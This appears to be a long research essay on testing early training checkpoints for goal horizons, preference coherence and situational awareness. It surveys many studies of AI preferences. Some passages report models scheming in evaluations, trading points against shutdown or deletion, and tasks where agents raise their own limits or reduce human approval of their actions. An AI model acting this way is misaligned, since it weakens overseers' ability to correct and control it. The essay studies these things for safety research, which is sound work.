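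However, the main analysis excluded models whose answers did not produce a consistent curve. The result therefore describes how models discount when they do so consistently, but can't show how common consistent discounting is. Early checkpoints are among the models most likely to be excluded. A model that always picked the first option, for example, would have no switching point from which to draw a curve.

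Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, found a model whose discounting ran the wrong way. They varied the delay d and the premium r, which is how much larger the later sum is in percentage terms, and fitted the probability of waiting as

P(later) = σ(b₀ + b_d · d + b_p · r)

Here σ is a function that turns any number into a probability, and the b terms are estimated from the choices. A longer delay should make waiting less attractive, so b_d should be negative, and a larger premium should make waiting more attractive, so b_p should be positive. The premium then has to grow with the delay to keep the probability of waiting constant.

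The premium needed to make Qwen3-4B choose the later reward fell as the delay grew. For example, if a 30% premium was just enough to make it wait one month, a smaller premium would have been enough for six months. No discount function that falls with delay can produce this pattern. For Qwen3-8B, the required premium rose with delay, as expected, although the model discounted only weakly over short delays.

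Qwen3-4B reasoned before it answered in this experiment. In another test, Tak and colleagues checked whether models followed basic rules of rational choice, such as preferring A to C if they prefer A to B and B to C. Models that reasoned first followed these rules more consistently, while those that answered directly often broke them. Reasoning can therefore make a model's choices more orderly in general and still leave it with a backward response to time, so a general consistency test can't replace one that involves delay.

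A newer experiment, reported by Mráz and Shenk (2026) in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, used a much larger model from the same family, Qwen3-32B. In each prompt, a user asked whether to take some money now or a different amount later. The prompts covered 768 combinations of amounts and delays, with delays from one hour to ten years. On average, the model switched to waiting when the later sum was 2.67 times the immediate one.

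Raising the later sum sometimes made the model less likely to recommend waiting, so Mráz and Shenk averaged the share of "now" answers across all the amounts instead of looking for a single amount at which the answer changed. This is a sensible way to summarise noisy choices, but it produces a number for any model, including one that answers at random, so researchers using it on an early checkpoint would need to report the underlying choices as well.

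### What the network represents

A model may contain more information about time than its choices show. Rios-Sialer and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from the internal activity of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 whether a text described a short-term or a long-term option. At layer 26 of 36, the probe was right 99.2% of the time on descriptions that contained no explicit words about time. When the researchers shuffled the labels as a control, accuracy dropped to about 50%.

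The researchers reduced the network's activity on 4,588 investment prompts to a few dimensions and found that time horizons were ordered by length. The order ran in different directions at earlier points in the prompt but settled where the user's message ended. Over the next few tokens, the activity separated into two groups that matched the option the model was about to choose. The researchers describe their plots of this activity as illustrations and did not formally test the clusters.

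The researchers used activation patching to find out which parts of the network affected the choice. They copied the activity of one component from a run on one prompt into a run on another and checked whether the answer changed. The components that mattered most were in the upper half of the network, especially the part of layer 24 that moves information between words. In one pair of prompts, the only difference was a sentence setting an eight-month deadline. The model chose $20,000 in six months with the sentence and $500,000 in ten years without it. Copying activity from the run with the deadline into the run without it could change the answer from $500,000 to $20,000.

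So the deadline did influence the choice, but perhaps not through planning. The $20,000 was listed first, and in the larger experiment the same model chose the larger sum when it had no deadline and the first option when it had a deadline of one to five years. The eight-month deadline may have triggered the same preference for the first option. If so, the network would represent the deadline accurately and the choice would depend on it, without the model computing which sum could arrive in time.

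Researchers can also push the network's activity in the direction associated with long-term options, a technique called steering. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, this raised the relative odds of a long-term completion by a factor of about 3.4. When Mráz and Shenk steered Qwen3-32B towards the long term, the later sum had to be only 1.12 times the immediate one for the model to wait, compared with 8.34 times when they steered it the other way. Steering in a random direction had smaller and less consistent effects.

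This is good evidence that the representation can affect choices, but it's less clear that it represents only time. Mráz and Shenk point out that long-term answers also tend to be more abstract and more concerned with prevention, so the direction may include those qualities too. They also found that moderately pushing the model towards the long term improved its travel plans, measured by the share of common-sense checks they passed, and pushing it towards the short term made them worse. Since the same direction affected both how patient the model seemed and how well it planned, if an early checkpoint lacks a developed version of that direction, a short apparent horizon and poor planning could have a common cause.

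### Waiting inside a task

All these choices concern hypothetical money, and in Mráz and Shenk's experiment the model was advising a user, not choosing for itself. A model could answer well because it has learned about personal finance, without having any lasting aim of its own. A model trained to collect coins could also fail all these tests and still pursue coins reliably. Experiments that require a model to act over many steps address the question more directly, although most still give the model its goal in the prompt.

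Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, adapted the marshmallow test, in which psychologists offer a child one treat now or two for waiting. At each of 20 steps, the model could claim a reward of 1 and end the task or keep waiting for a reward of 2 at the end. Across eight models and 84,540 runs, the models waited to the end in 82.4% of runs. About 6% of runs ended at the first step.

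Some models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Devstral-Small-2505, also tended to give up late. This is hard to explain as impatience. A model with a fixed discount function λ should wait at step t if

2 · λ(20 − t) > 1

The remaining delay, 20 − t, gets shorter at every step. If λ falls with delay and waiting is worthwhile for a model at step 1, waiting should be even more worthwhile at step 15. The choices of a model that waits 15 steps and then claims the smaller reward therefore don't fit any such function.

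A simpler explanation is that small inconsistencies add up. Waiting to the end means making the same choice 20 times in a row, and the models ran with some randomness in their output. A model that chose to wait 99% of the time at each step would reach the end in about 82% of runs, but at 95% that falls to about 36%. An early checkpoint with a strong but slightly unreliable preference for the larger reward could therefore fail most of its long waits and appear to have a short horizon. Researchers can detect this by checking the choice at each step as well as the final outcome.

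The role in the prompt also had a large effect. Compared with an adult persona, a child persona multiplied the odds of claiming at any given step by 8.65, and a senior persona multiplied them by 5.6. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026) reports a companion experiment on one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which waited to the end in 75.9% of 19,200 runs. Without the age and craving personas, it almost always waited, so much of its apparent impatience came from the role. Its patience may also be partly learned, since the marshmallow test is famous and waiting is widely known to be the admirable choice. Each wait took place within a single episode, so these experiments don't show what a model wants after an episode ends.

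The prompt can also determine how far ahead a model appears to plan. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) describes agents that played economic games either with an instruction to be short-sighted or with the aim of maximising their total over many rounds. When the prompt left out the number of rounds, the agents behaved as if mixing short-sighted and long-term play at random, and the result depended heavily on the model. This complicates measuring a model's own horizon, because the natural method is to leave the horizon out of the prompt and see what the model does.

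Longer simulations give models more chances to appear short-sighted for reasons other than preferring sooner rewards. In *CEO-Bench* (2026), models run a simulated business and try to end with as much cash as possible. In a 50-day version, a tenth of the usual length, every model still finished with no more cash than it started with. Because the models also failed at this near-term goal, their poor results over the full period don't show that they neglected the distant future. *SidConArena* (2026), which tests agents in a trading game, describes an agent whose decisions each looked reasonable but did not add up to a long-term investment plan. In the supply-chain simulations of *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026), agents gave too little weight to stock they had already ordered but not yet received. To someone who saw only their orders, this mistake could look like caring too much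 about the present.

A mistake about the date can even produce the sharp cutoff that researchers would look for as a sign of a time-limited goal. In *MerchantBench* (2026), which has agents run an online shop, an agent based on the model Qwen3.7-Max decided on day 282 that the simulation would end on day 285. It stopped filling vacant product slots, although 83 days remained, and corrected itself only after day 285 had passed. The agent had only got the end date wrong, but during those few days it behaved as one would expect of an agent with no interest in anything after day 285.

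## Whether preferences become more coherent as models become more capable

The objection to early testing assumes that weak models choose incoherently and strong ones don't. The deadline tests partly support this. The smallest models did worst, but some much more capable ones also chose based on the order of the options when no answer was clearly right. Studies of models' preferences in general, not just those about time, give a better idea of how coherence varies with capability.

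People who expect coherence to rise with capability often have a theoretical reason. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a coin to swap B for A, another to swap A for C and a third to swap C for B, ending up with what it started with but three coins poorer. *There are no coherence theorems* sets out the argument based on such cases. Certain theorems supposedly show that an agent risks these losses unless its choices maximise expected utility. Advanced agents will avoid such losses, the argument goes, so their choices will maximise expected utility. The essay rejects the first step, arguing that no such theorems exist. Even if the argument worked, it would apply to very advanced agents, and it wouldn't show how much coherence to expect from a half-trained one.

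### One ranking for 500 outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues measured coherence in 23 models as part of the same project that produced their discount curves. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed each model two outcomes at a time and asked which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question 20 times, ten with the outcomes in each order, and recorded how often the model chose each one. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they asked about roughly 9,000 pairs and concentrated on those that seemed close in value.

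The researchers then tried to explain all of a model's choices with a single ranking. They used a Thurstonian model, which assumes that the value of each outcome x fluctuates around an average μ(x) with variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If two averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome 84% of the time. A computer searches for the averages and variances that best fit the recorded choices, and the researchers check whether these predict the more frequent choice on pairs left out of the fit.

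The fitted values predicted 92.0% of GPT-4o's held-out choices, compared with 50.3% for a simulated chooser that answered at random. Accuracy rose with a model's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test used to measure capability, with a correlation of about 0.76. Circular preferences also became rarer, falling below 1% for the largest models. Choosing at random between each pair of three options produces a cycle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns are circular.

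This is good evidence of a trend, but the models were all finished chat models, not early checkpoints. They came from several developers and differ in training data and tuning as well as in capability. The fit is also lenient in counting a prediction as correct if it matches the more frequent choice, so a model that favoured the better outcome only 55% of the time could still score well. A horizon test could tolerate that much noise with enough trials. With 20 trials per pair, even the random chooser seemed to favour one outcome by about 59% to 41% on average, because 20 coin tosses rarely split evenly.

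Mazeika and colleagues also interpret order effects more charitably, as a model's way of expressing indifference when it has to pick something. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever came first. When they raised the sum to $10,000, it took the money in both orders, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it took the car in both. Treating order-dependent answers as a 50–50 preference made the fitted rankings more accurate across many models.

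Near-indifference between the options could explain why Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the order of the options when they had no deadline, but not why Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 did so under a two-year deadline, since one of the sums would arrive after it. Researchers could test an early checkpoint for near-indifference by improving one of the offers. If the checkpoint still takes whichever option is listed first when the later reward rises from 30 coins to 300, it isn't close to indifferent between them. Nor does it have a short horizon, because a model that cared only about the episode would take the immediate coins in both orders.

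There are also signs of the trend inside the networks. Mazeika and colleagues trained probes to predict the fitted values from a model's internal activity. In the smallest model they probed, Llama-3.2-1B, the probe did little better than chance, while in larger models it approached the accuracy of the fit itself. More capable models also had more similar rankings, which they suspect is due to overlapping pretraining data. If so, a model might have a fairly coherent ranking before reinforcement learning starts. But a ranking learned from text might mostly reflect what people tend to prefer and have little bearing on what the model will later pursue.

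### Means, ends and open questions

A model could rank outcomes consistently without seeing that one leads to another, and a horizon test depends on that connection. Mazeika and colleagues looked for it with 20 two-step processes, each with two starting situations and two possible results. Suppose hard work leads to a promotion 70% of the time and coasting does so 20% of the time. If a promotion is worth 10 to the model and no promotion is worth 0, hard work should be worth 7 and coasting 2. In general, a starting situation s should have the value

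V(s) = Σ P(s′ | s) · r(s′)

where s′ is a possible result and r(s′) is its worth. The researchers compared the value a model seemed to place on each starting situation with the best fit of this kind. The mismatch shrank as capability rose, which suggests that more capable models value means for their ends.

The fit became much worse when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making promotion less likely. They take this as further evidence that the models' preferences follow real cause and effect. But a model that had absorbed the common view that hard work is good would show the same pattern without reasoning about its effects. The coin game's rules are arbitrary, so a checkpoint that has learned from thousands of stories to value hard work as a route to promotion may still fail to value a lever that opens a vault 45 steps later.

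The researchers also asked questions with no listed options, such as which painting a model would save from a fire at a particular museum, and compared each answer with the model's ranking from forced choices. The largest models named their top-ranked option more than 60% of the time, compared with 36.6% for Llama-3.1-8B. So the rankings carry over to a different kind of question, though even the largest models often named an option they had ranked lower.

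### When a preferred outcome depends on good work

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, June 2026) tests whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. Zhou and Ackerman first repeated the forced-choice method with seven models on four subjects: religions, animal species, countries and public policies. The fitted rankings predicted 94% of held-out choices on average and at least 89% in every case. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, averaged about the same as the others, so a fairly small recent model can be nearly as consistent as larger ones on a narrow set of outcomes.

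The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and translated Chinese into English. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor promised to fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. In one version the outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three language models judged each pair of entries without seeing what the sponsor had promised.

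If the preferences had acted as incentives, the entries written for preferred outcomes should have won more often. They won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage. When Zhou and Ackerman added a direct appeal for effort, the resulting entries won 76.8% of the time, with a reliable improvement in 25 of the 28 combinations, so the models could do better work and the judges could detect it. Telling a model it was "world-class" instead of "skilled" also helped.

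The models may not have believed in the sponsor, or may have treated the promise as background to the task. They didn't ignore such promises entirely, since entries written to win funding for something harmful were worse than entries written with no sponsor. But developers train models to avoid helping with harm, so the drop in quality may reflect that training more than the models' own rankings. The experiment shows that a model can have a coherent ranking that doesn't affect the quality of its work. A checkpoint's stated preference for 30 coins in the next episode therefore doesn't show that it would give up anything to get them.

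### Preferences that have to be traded off

Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, made the choice itself costly, at least within a hypothetical game. A model picks 1, 2 or 3, receives that many points, and has instructions to maximise its points. But picking 3 also brings something it might want to avoid, such as shutdown, deletion, more human oversight or less computing power, at an intensity from 0 to 10. In another version, picking 2 earns free time. The researchers ran each prompt 50 times at each intensity and fitted

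logit P(3) = β₀ + β₁ · intensity

where P(3) is the probability of picking 3 (or, equivalently, of taking the most points). The logit turns a probability into a number that can take any value, and equals zero when the probability is one half. The model therefore switches at an intensity of −β₀/β₁. If β₀ is 4 and β₁ is −0.8, for example, it mostly picks 3 below an intensity of 5 and mostly avoids it above.

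The study tested eight leading models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families on six kinds of consequence, making 48 combinations. Intensity had a statistically significant effect in 23 of them, but only 15 had a switching point within the range tested. The researchers judged five, or 10.4%, to show meaningfully coherent preferences, though the paper's introduction gives 8.3%. They found no trade-off in 26 combinations.

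Much of this is weaker evidence of incoherence than it looks. A model that always takes the 3 points is consistent. It may not care about a shutdown in a hypothetical game, or it may be following the instruction to maximise points. Mikaelson and colleagues were looking for signs that models care about their own welfare, so indifference and incoherence both count against a model here. The unstable transitions are stronger evidence of incoherence. In 45.8% of the combinations, the choices did not shift in an orderly way as intensity rose. The models tested were among the most capable of their time, so general capability had not guaranteed orderly trade-offs.

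Two features of the design would be useful in a horizon test. At intensity 0, the prompt mentions shutdown but nothing bad happens, which shows whether a model is reacting to the word itself. The coin game could likewise include offers that mention the next episode but promise no coins in it. The researchers also compared a final round with a game of several rounds. A model that avoided shutdown only to score more points later should stop avoiding it in the final round. The results didn't fit this strategy, so when a choice seems to protect future rewards, researchers need to check whether it changes when no future rewards are possible.

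### Errors that vary from one attempt to the next

Published in early 2026, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, seem to contradict the finding that capable models are more coherent. Their work came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. They asked whether AI systems fail by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by doing something different each time. To find out, they gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

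error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around their own average. Error-incoherence is variance as a share of total error. A value of 0 means the model fails the same way every time, and a value near 1 means its error comes almost entirely from variance.

Error-incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance, can rise as a model makes fewer mistakes. Suppose the right answer to a question is A, and a model answers B in a fraction w of attempts and A in the rest. Under the Brier score, one of the study's measures of error, bias² is 2w², variance is 2w(1 − w) and total error is 2w. Error-incoherence is therefore 1 − w.

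| Wrong answers | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 50% |
| 10% | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.2 | 90% |

The model that is wrong only a tenth of the time has the highest share of "incoherent" errors. Over many questions, that share can also fall as a model improves, if the mistakes that remain are ones it makes every time.

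Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. Accuracy was similar in both groups, but the errors in the longer attempts were more incoherent.

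On easy questions, error-incoherence was lower in larger Qwen3 models than in smaller ones. On the hardest questions, it stayed level or rose with size, though the researchers call the rise noisy. Some of the rise may come from the arithmetic above, since larger models also got more of the hard questions right.

In one experiment that bears directly on goals, researchers trained small networks of various sizes to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks got larger, bias fell faster than variance. The researchers infer that the networks learned the right target sooner than they learned to follow a long path to it reliably. An early checkpoint might similarly have a goal before it can pursue it reliably, which is one half of the objection to early testing. But these networks were copying a procedure with a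 target built in, so the experiment doesn't show that language models acquire goals in this order.

### The dispute over the word "incoherent"

Critics objected mainly to the paper's definition of incoherence. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, gives the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Almost all of its error is variance, so it counts as highly incoherent, even though it hardly ever fails. RobertM sees no reason to think such a model couldn't pursue a harmful goal. He also argues that the paper emphasised the few settings in which larger models did worse, and that the small networks in the optimiser experiment missed the target because they lacked ability, not because they aimed at something else.

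Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, conceded that parts of the accompanying blog post were sloppy but defended the paper itself. The revised post by Hägele and colleagues describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent. Sohl-Dickstein thinks the trend with model size is complex but the trend with task length is "extremely robust", so he expects more capable models doing longer tasks to make more incoherent errors. He thinks a model whose unintended behaviour is mostly variance is safer, because any wrong goal it pursues would differ from one run to the next. Another co-author, replying under RobertM's post, said that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what they had measured.

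RobertM's point about ability is the most important one for early checkpoints. If the intended behaviour was to wait, the error of a checkpoint that always takes the nearer coins because it can't represent delay would be all bias. The same would be true of a model that understands the offer but doesn't care about later coins. The decomposition describes the pattern of failures but doesn't show whether a goal or a missing ability produced them.

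*Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* also criticizes the finding about length. It suggests that a long argument can make more of a question's answers look plausible than a short one can. If so, longer attempts would end in more varied answers because of the question, whichever model was answering. Comparing attempts at the same question doesn't rule this out.

*The "Hot Mess" paper conflates three distinct failure modes* proposes separating errors by cause. A model may lose track of information it had earlier, fail to look for information it needs, or have all the information and still choose badly. Its author expects the first to cause most errors in long tasks and suggests repeating the relevant information just before the decision. That is only a prediction so far, but researchers could easily add the check to a coin game. If a checkpoint takes the nearer coins at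 step 40 but waits when reminded of the later offer, it had forgotten the offer, so taking the nearer coins is weak evidence about its horizon.

### Why the two findings are compatible

Mazeika and colleagues measured whether a model's stated preferences are consistent with one another, which doesn't require a correct answer. Hägele and colleagues measured how much a model's mistakes vary on tasks that do have one. A model can rank 500 outcomes consistently and still make a different mistake each time it attempts a hard physics problem.

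The same model can be coherent by one measure and incoherent by the other. For example, a poor checkpoint that answers "B" to everything has zero error-incoherence on multiple-choice questions with a fixed order, because its errors never vary. In the forced-choice test, swapping the options turns each of its preferences into a 50–50 split, so it has no ranking. Sohl-Dickstein accepts that a broken model which always gives the same answer counts as extremely coherent by his team's measure. Low error-incoherence in an early checkpoint is therefore not evidence that it has preferences to measure.

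The tasks also differ in length. In the forced-choice test the model answers with a single letter, while error-incoherence was highest after long reasoning or many actions. More capable models may therefore become more consistent when comparing two outcomes but still be erratic when pursuing one over hundreds of steps.

### What a weaker model can do without

A horizon test involves only a few kinds of outcome, such as 10 coins now, 30 later in the episode and 30 after it ends. The checkpoint has to rank these consistently, but it doesn't need consistent preferences about unrelated outcomes. For example, it could have circular preferences about public policy and still reliably prefer more coins to fewer. A low score on a broad coherence test is therefore a warning, but it doesn't rule out a useful horizon test.

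The checkpoint's choices can also vary from one run to the next. If it waits for the larger reward 60% of the time, 20 trials would leave a standard error of about 11 percentage points, too much to distinguish it from a coin toss. Running 1,000 trials would reduce the error to about 1.5 points. Hägele and colleagues similarly found that when they averaged a model's answers in groups, variance fell in proportion to the size of the group while bias stayed the same. Repetition can't remove a consistent bias towards option A. An overall average can also hide differences between versions of the prompt. A checkpoint that waits 60% of the time overall may always wait in one kind of story and seldom in the others, and the story in which it always waits is the one to investigate for safety.

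For its goal horizon to be measurable, the checkpoint must respond consistently to the amounts and delays on offer and have the other abilities that any horizon test relies on. Success on familiar examples about work and promotion doesn't show that it connects a sacrifice with a later reward under the game's own rules, nor does a coherent ranking show that its preferences affect what it does. It doesn't need to carry out a long plan without mistakes if the test has few steps.

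A checkpoint's general capability doesn't reliably indicate whether it meets these conditions. A 9-billion-parameter model ranked a narrow set of outcomes about as consistently as larger ones, and some leading models made disorderly trade-offs in a simple game. These studies also compared separately trained, finished models, so they can't show when this consistency appears during a single training run, or whether it appears before the model understands that it is in training.

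## When consistent choice and situational awareness appear during training

A small finished model is a poor substitute for an early checkpoint of a large one, because it has gone through every stage of training, including those that teach it to answer questions and to favour some answers over others. The checkpoint may be far larger and still have had none of that tuning. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 language models choose between tasks and then perform them, and found that more capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences. But those models may also have had better tuning, which could explain the trend. To find out which part of training makes choices coherent, researchers have to compare copies of one model saved at different points in training.

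Few developers publish such copies, so much of the evidence comes from OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. After pretraining, an OLMo model usually goes through three more stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it learns to imitate example answers. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it trains on pairs of answers and learns to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. The last stage is reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check.

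### Skills that pretraining brings

Pretraining seems to add skills in a fairly regular order. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tested checkpoints from four model families on 91 small tasks over the first trillion tokens of pretraining. Copying came first, followed by simple changes to words and extracting facts from a passage, then logic and general knowledge, with multi-step arithmetic near the end. The order was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. In 54 of 76 cases, a task that combines skills, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING", came no earlier than the skills it combines. In only three cases did it come before both of them.

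Choosing between 10 coins at step 5 and 30 at step 50 is also a combined task, because the model has to compare the amounts, compare the delays and weigh one difference against the other. If the pattern extends to this kind of choice, researchers could use questions with right answers to find the first checkpoint that can make both comparisons, and wait until then to run a horizon test. This is a guess, because Liu and colleagues tested nothing resembling a preference or a long plan. The order in which skills appeared was also consistent across models only when they counted a skill as learned at a fixed accuracy. When they measured each model against its own best score, the models agreed substantially less.

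A checkpoint may show a behaviour when prompted well before researchers can produce it by steering the model's internal activity. In *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, She, Li and colleagues (2025) saved a checkpoint of CrystalCoder every 15,000 steps, tuned each one lightly on dialogue, and tried to steer it towards anger. Steering had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through training, when its effect rose sharply, but the model could express anger on request before then. Anger and fear became steerable earlier than sadness, surprise and disgust, and the results for those last three were still inconclusive at the end of training.

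She et al. suggest that steering works only once the activity for a concept separates cleanly from the activity for its opposite. Mráz and Shenk's method of steering Qwen3-32B towards patience might therefore do nothing to a half-trained model, even one that can already talk sensibly about waiting. A failed attempt to steer an early checkpoint would then be weak evidence that it lacks any representation of the future.

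### When choices settle

The largest checkpoint study so far, *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026), is about sycophancy, a model's tendency to give way to a user who disagrees with it. The study covers 741 checkpoints of 30 open models, 504 of them from pretraining. Each trial presents a short moral account and an answer the researchers wrote for the model, either "wrong" or "acceptable". The user then disagrees, challenges the answer or makes a neutral remark, and the model gives a second verdict.

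At the end of the first pretraining stage, OLMo-3 7B abandoned the planted verdict 46% of the time after a neutral remark. Every account appears once with each verdict, so a model that ignored the planted answer completely would abandon it half the time, however firm its own view. The 46% rate is close to that, which means an answer already in the conversation had very little influence on the next one, though the model may still have had a firm view of its own. A checkpoint like this would probably struggle to wait 20 steps for a larger reward, because it would be deciding almost afresh at each step.

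Disagreement from the user raised the rate of abandonment by 24 percentage points at that checkpoint. The increase grew to 59 points within the first 2,000 steps of the next stage, when the developers added text containing instructions. In Apertus v1 8B, the increase stayed small until SFT, while in K2-Horizon 3.7B the tendency was already present at the first checkpoint Huang and Cai could test. How much a model gives way seems to depend on what its training data contain, and the name of the training stage is a poor guide.

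Huang and Cai also examined which questions a model gives way on under pressure. They tested how well each earlier checkpoint's pattern predicted the released model's, after allowing for what that checkpoint did without pressure. A score of 0 means the checkpoint's pattern adds nothing to the prediction, and 1 means it predicts the final pattern perfectly. In the three models they followed most closely, no pretraining checkpoint scored above 0.15. For the reasoning version of OLMo-3 7B, the SFT checkpoint scored 0.89 and the DPO checkpoint 0.91. Most neighbouring pretraining checkpoints barely predicted each other's patterns. K2-Horizon was an exception, with a pattern that persisted through the later part of pretraining, but that pattern did little to predict the released model's.

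Different tuning of the same base model also produced different patterns. For Tülu-3 8B, its own DPO checkpoint removed 85% of the remaining prediction error, while a sibling model tuned from the same base removed 19%. Balesni and colleagues require a finding from an easier setting to carry over to the training run that matters. These results don't concern goals, but the disposition they measure mostly failed to carry over from pretraining. If goal horizons behave the same way, a null result on a pretraining checkpoint would be weak evidence about the released model.

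Dispositions can also change late in training. In *More Capable Models Are Better At In-Context Scheming* (2025), Apollo Research compared a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4 with the released version. It found that the released model schemed about half as often when the prompt gave no goal, or gave one without emphasizing it. The difference was not significant when the prompt strongly emphasized the goal.

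*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026) is more directly about preference. Valence is how good or bad a state is. The researchers averaged a model's internal activity over passages describing good states, such as contentment, and bad ones, such as dread, and used the difference between the two averages as a steering direction. The model then wrote six times about each of two meaningless places, with names like "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". The researchers steered it only while it was processing and writing about one of them. They then turned the steering off and asked the model which zone it would continue in.

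More positive steering made the model more likely to choose the steered zone. Part of this effect came from the text, since a steered model writes more cheerful descriptions. To isolate the rest, Berg and Kaiser compared the choice with the one the model made after reprocessing the same text without steering. A difference remained in OLMo-2-32B and was robust in five of the seven models they tested, so steering had also changed the stored computation in a way that later affected the choice.

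They then gave the same transcripts to four checkpoints of OLMo-2-32B. Both effects were small in the base model, larger after SFT and close to their final size after DPO. The steering direction hardly changed across checkpoints, so the base model already represented good and bad states, but the representation had little influence on its choices. Under a deadline, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 similarly represented time in an orderly way but did not choose coherently. Finding a concept of later reward inside a base model would therefore be poor evidence that the concept guides its choices.

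The experiment covered only four checkpoints of one model and involved no delay. Some of the growth could also have a more mundane explanation. Berg and Kaiser measured the effect as a difference in log probability between the two zones, so if tuning simply made the model's answers more decisive, the same underlying leaning would produce a larger number. The finished model also wrote the transcripts, so they may have suited the later checkpoints better. The effect was about as strong when the passages described a visit by someone called Maya, which suggests that the model had learned something about the zone rather than about its own experience.

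*The Value Axis* (2026) gives more direct evidence that DPO can create a preference. It describes an internal direction that indicates whether a model is on the right track. The researchers used DPO to train 50 models to pick one particular word from a short list. The direction was most active on that word in 21% of trials before training, close to chance, and in 36.2% afterwards. DPO can evidently attach internal value to an arbitrary option, although in most trials the direction was still more active on another word.

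Tuning also helps models keep track of what they have read, which matters when one of the offers came several turns ago. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports that recall failures in OLMo-2-7B fell from 194 in 400 for the base model to 58 after SFT, then hardly changed. But in a related model trained by reinforcement learning to write code, recall at one level of difficulty fell from 59% to 51% over 2,400 steps.

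Some leanings do start in pretraining and last. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied reward models, which developers build from language models and use to score another model's answers during training. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, reward models built on Google's Gemma favoured words like "love", and those built on Meta's Llama favoured words like "freedom". The underlying pretrained models showed the same difference. Christian and colleagues then trained one reward model of each kind on the same set of about 77,000 human preferences, saving a copy every 1,000 steps. The gap narrowed at first, levelled off about a third of the way through, and never closed. In other runs, offsetting the gap took roughly 100,000 preferences or more.

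A broad leaning can therefore survive tuning that changes how a model responds to particular questions. A goal horizon might resemble the broad leaning or the particular responses. A general preference for long-term outcomes could come from pretraining text and persist, while the willingness to give up coins for the next episode could form entirely in later training. Ranking single words is very different from pursuing a goal, so the reward model result is only a reason to take seriously the possibility that such a preference persists from pretraining.

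### When awareness appears

In 2025, leading models were still poor at using facts about their own situation. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues gave seven finished models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, eleven tasks with an unexplained obstacle in the model's own set-up. In one, a settings file limits how much the model can write at a time, and the model has to discover the limit and raise it. In another, the model has to change how often a human must approve its actions. A model passed a task if it succeeded in more than 20% of 50 attempts. The models passed three of the eleven tasks. In a safety case, the researchers would treat a model that passed fewer than nine as lacking basic situational awareness.

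That threshold suits an argument that a model is unable to scheme, but early testing needs confidence that the model has no reason to hide its preferences. Phuong and colleagues tested whether agents could find and use information about their deployment, and deliberately left aside how much the agents know about training. A model could fail to find a settings file and still know that researchers retrain models whose answers they dislike. A checkpoint's low score on these tasks therefore wouldn't show that it is naive about training.

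By 2026, researchers were looking for awareness in the checkpoints themselves, mostly in the narrower form of recognising a test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used 16 pairs of prompts, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator", to derive a direction in a model's activity meant to separate ordinary use from evaluation. They then tested whether this direction separated real user conversations from questions in an honesty benchmark. It did so to some extent in the base versions of Olmo 3 7B and 32B, and noticeably better after SFT, with little change after that.

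This may overstate what the base models understood. Benchmark questions differ from real conversations in topic and style, and the direction could reflect those differences. Models seldom mentioned being tested. A judge model found some sign of it in 0.9% of the 32B base model's outputs, 3.4% after SFT and 6.1% in the final reasoning version. The prompts with the strongest internal signal were not reliably the ones where a model mentioned a test, so the lack of a mention doesn't show that the distinction is missing.

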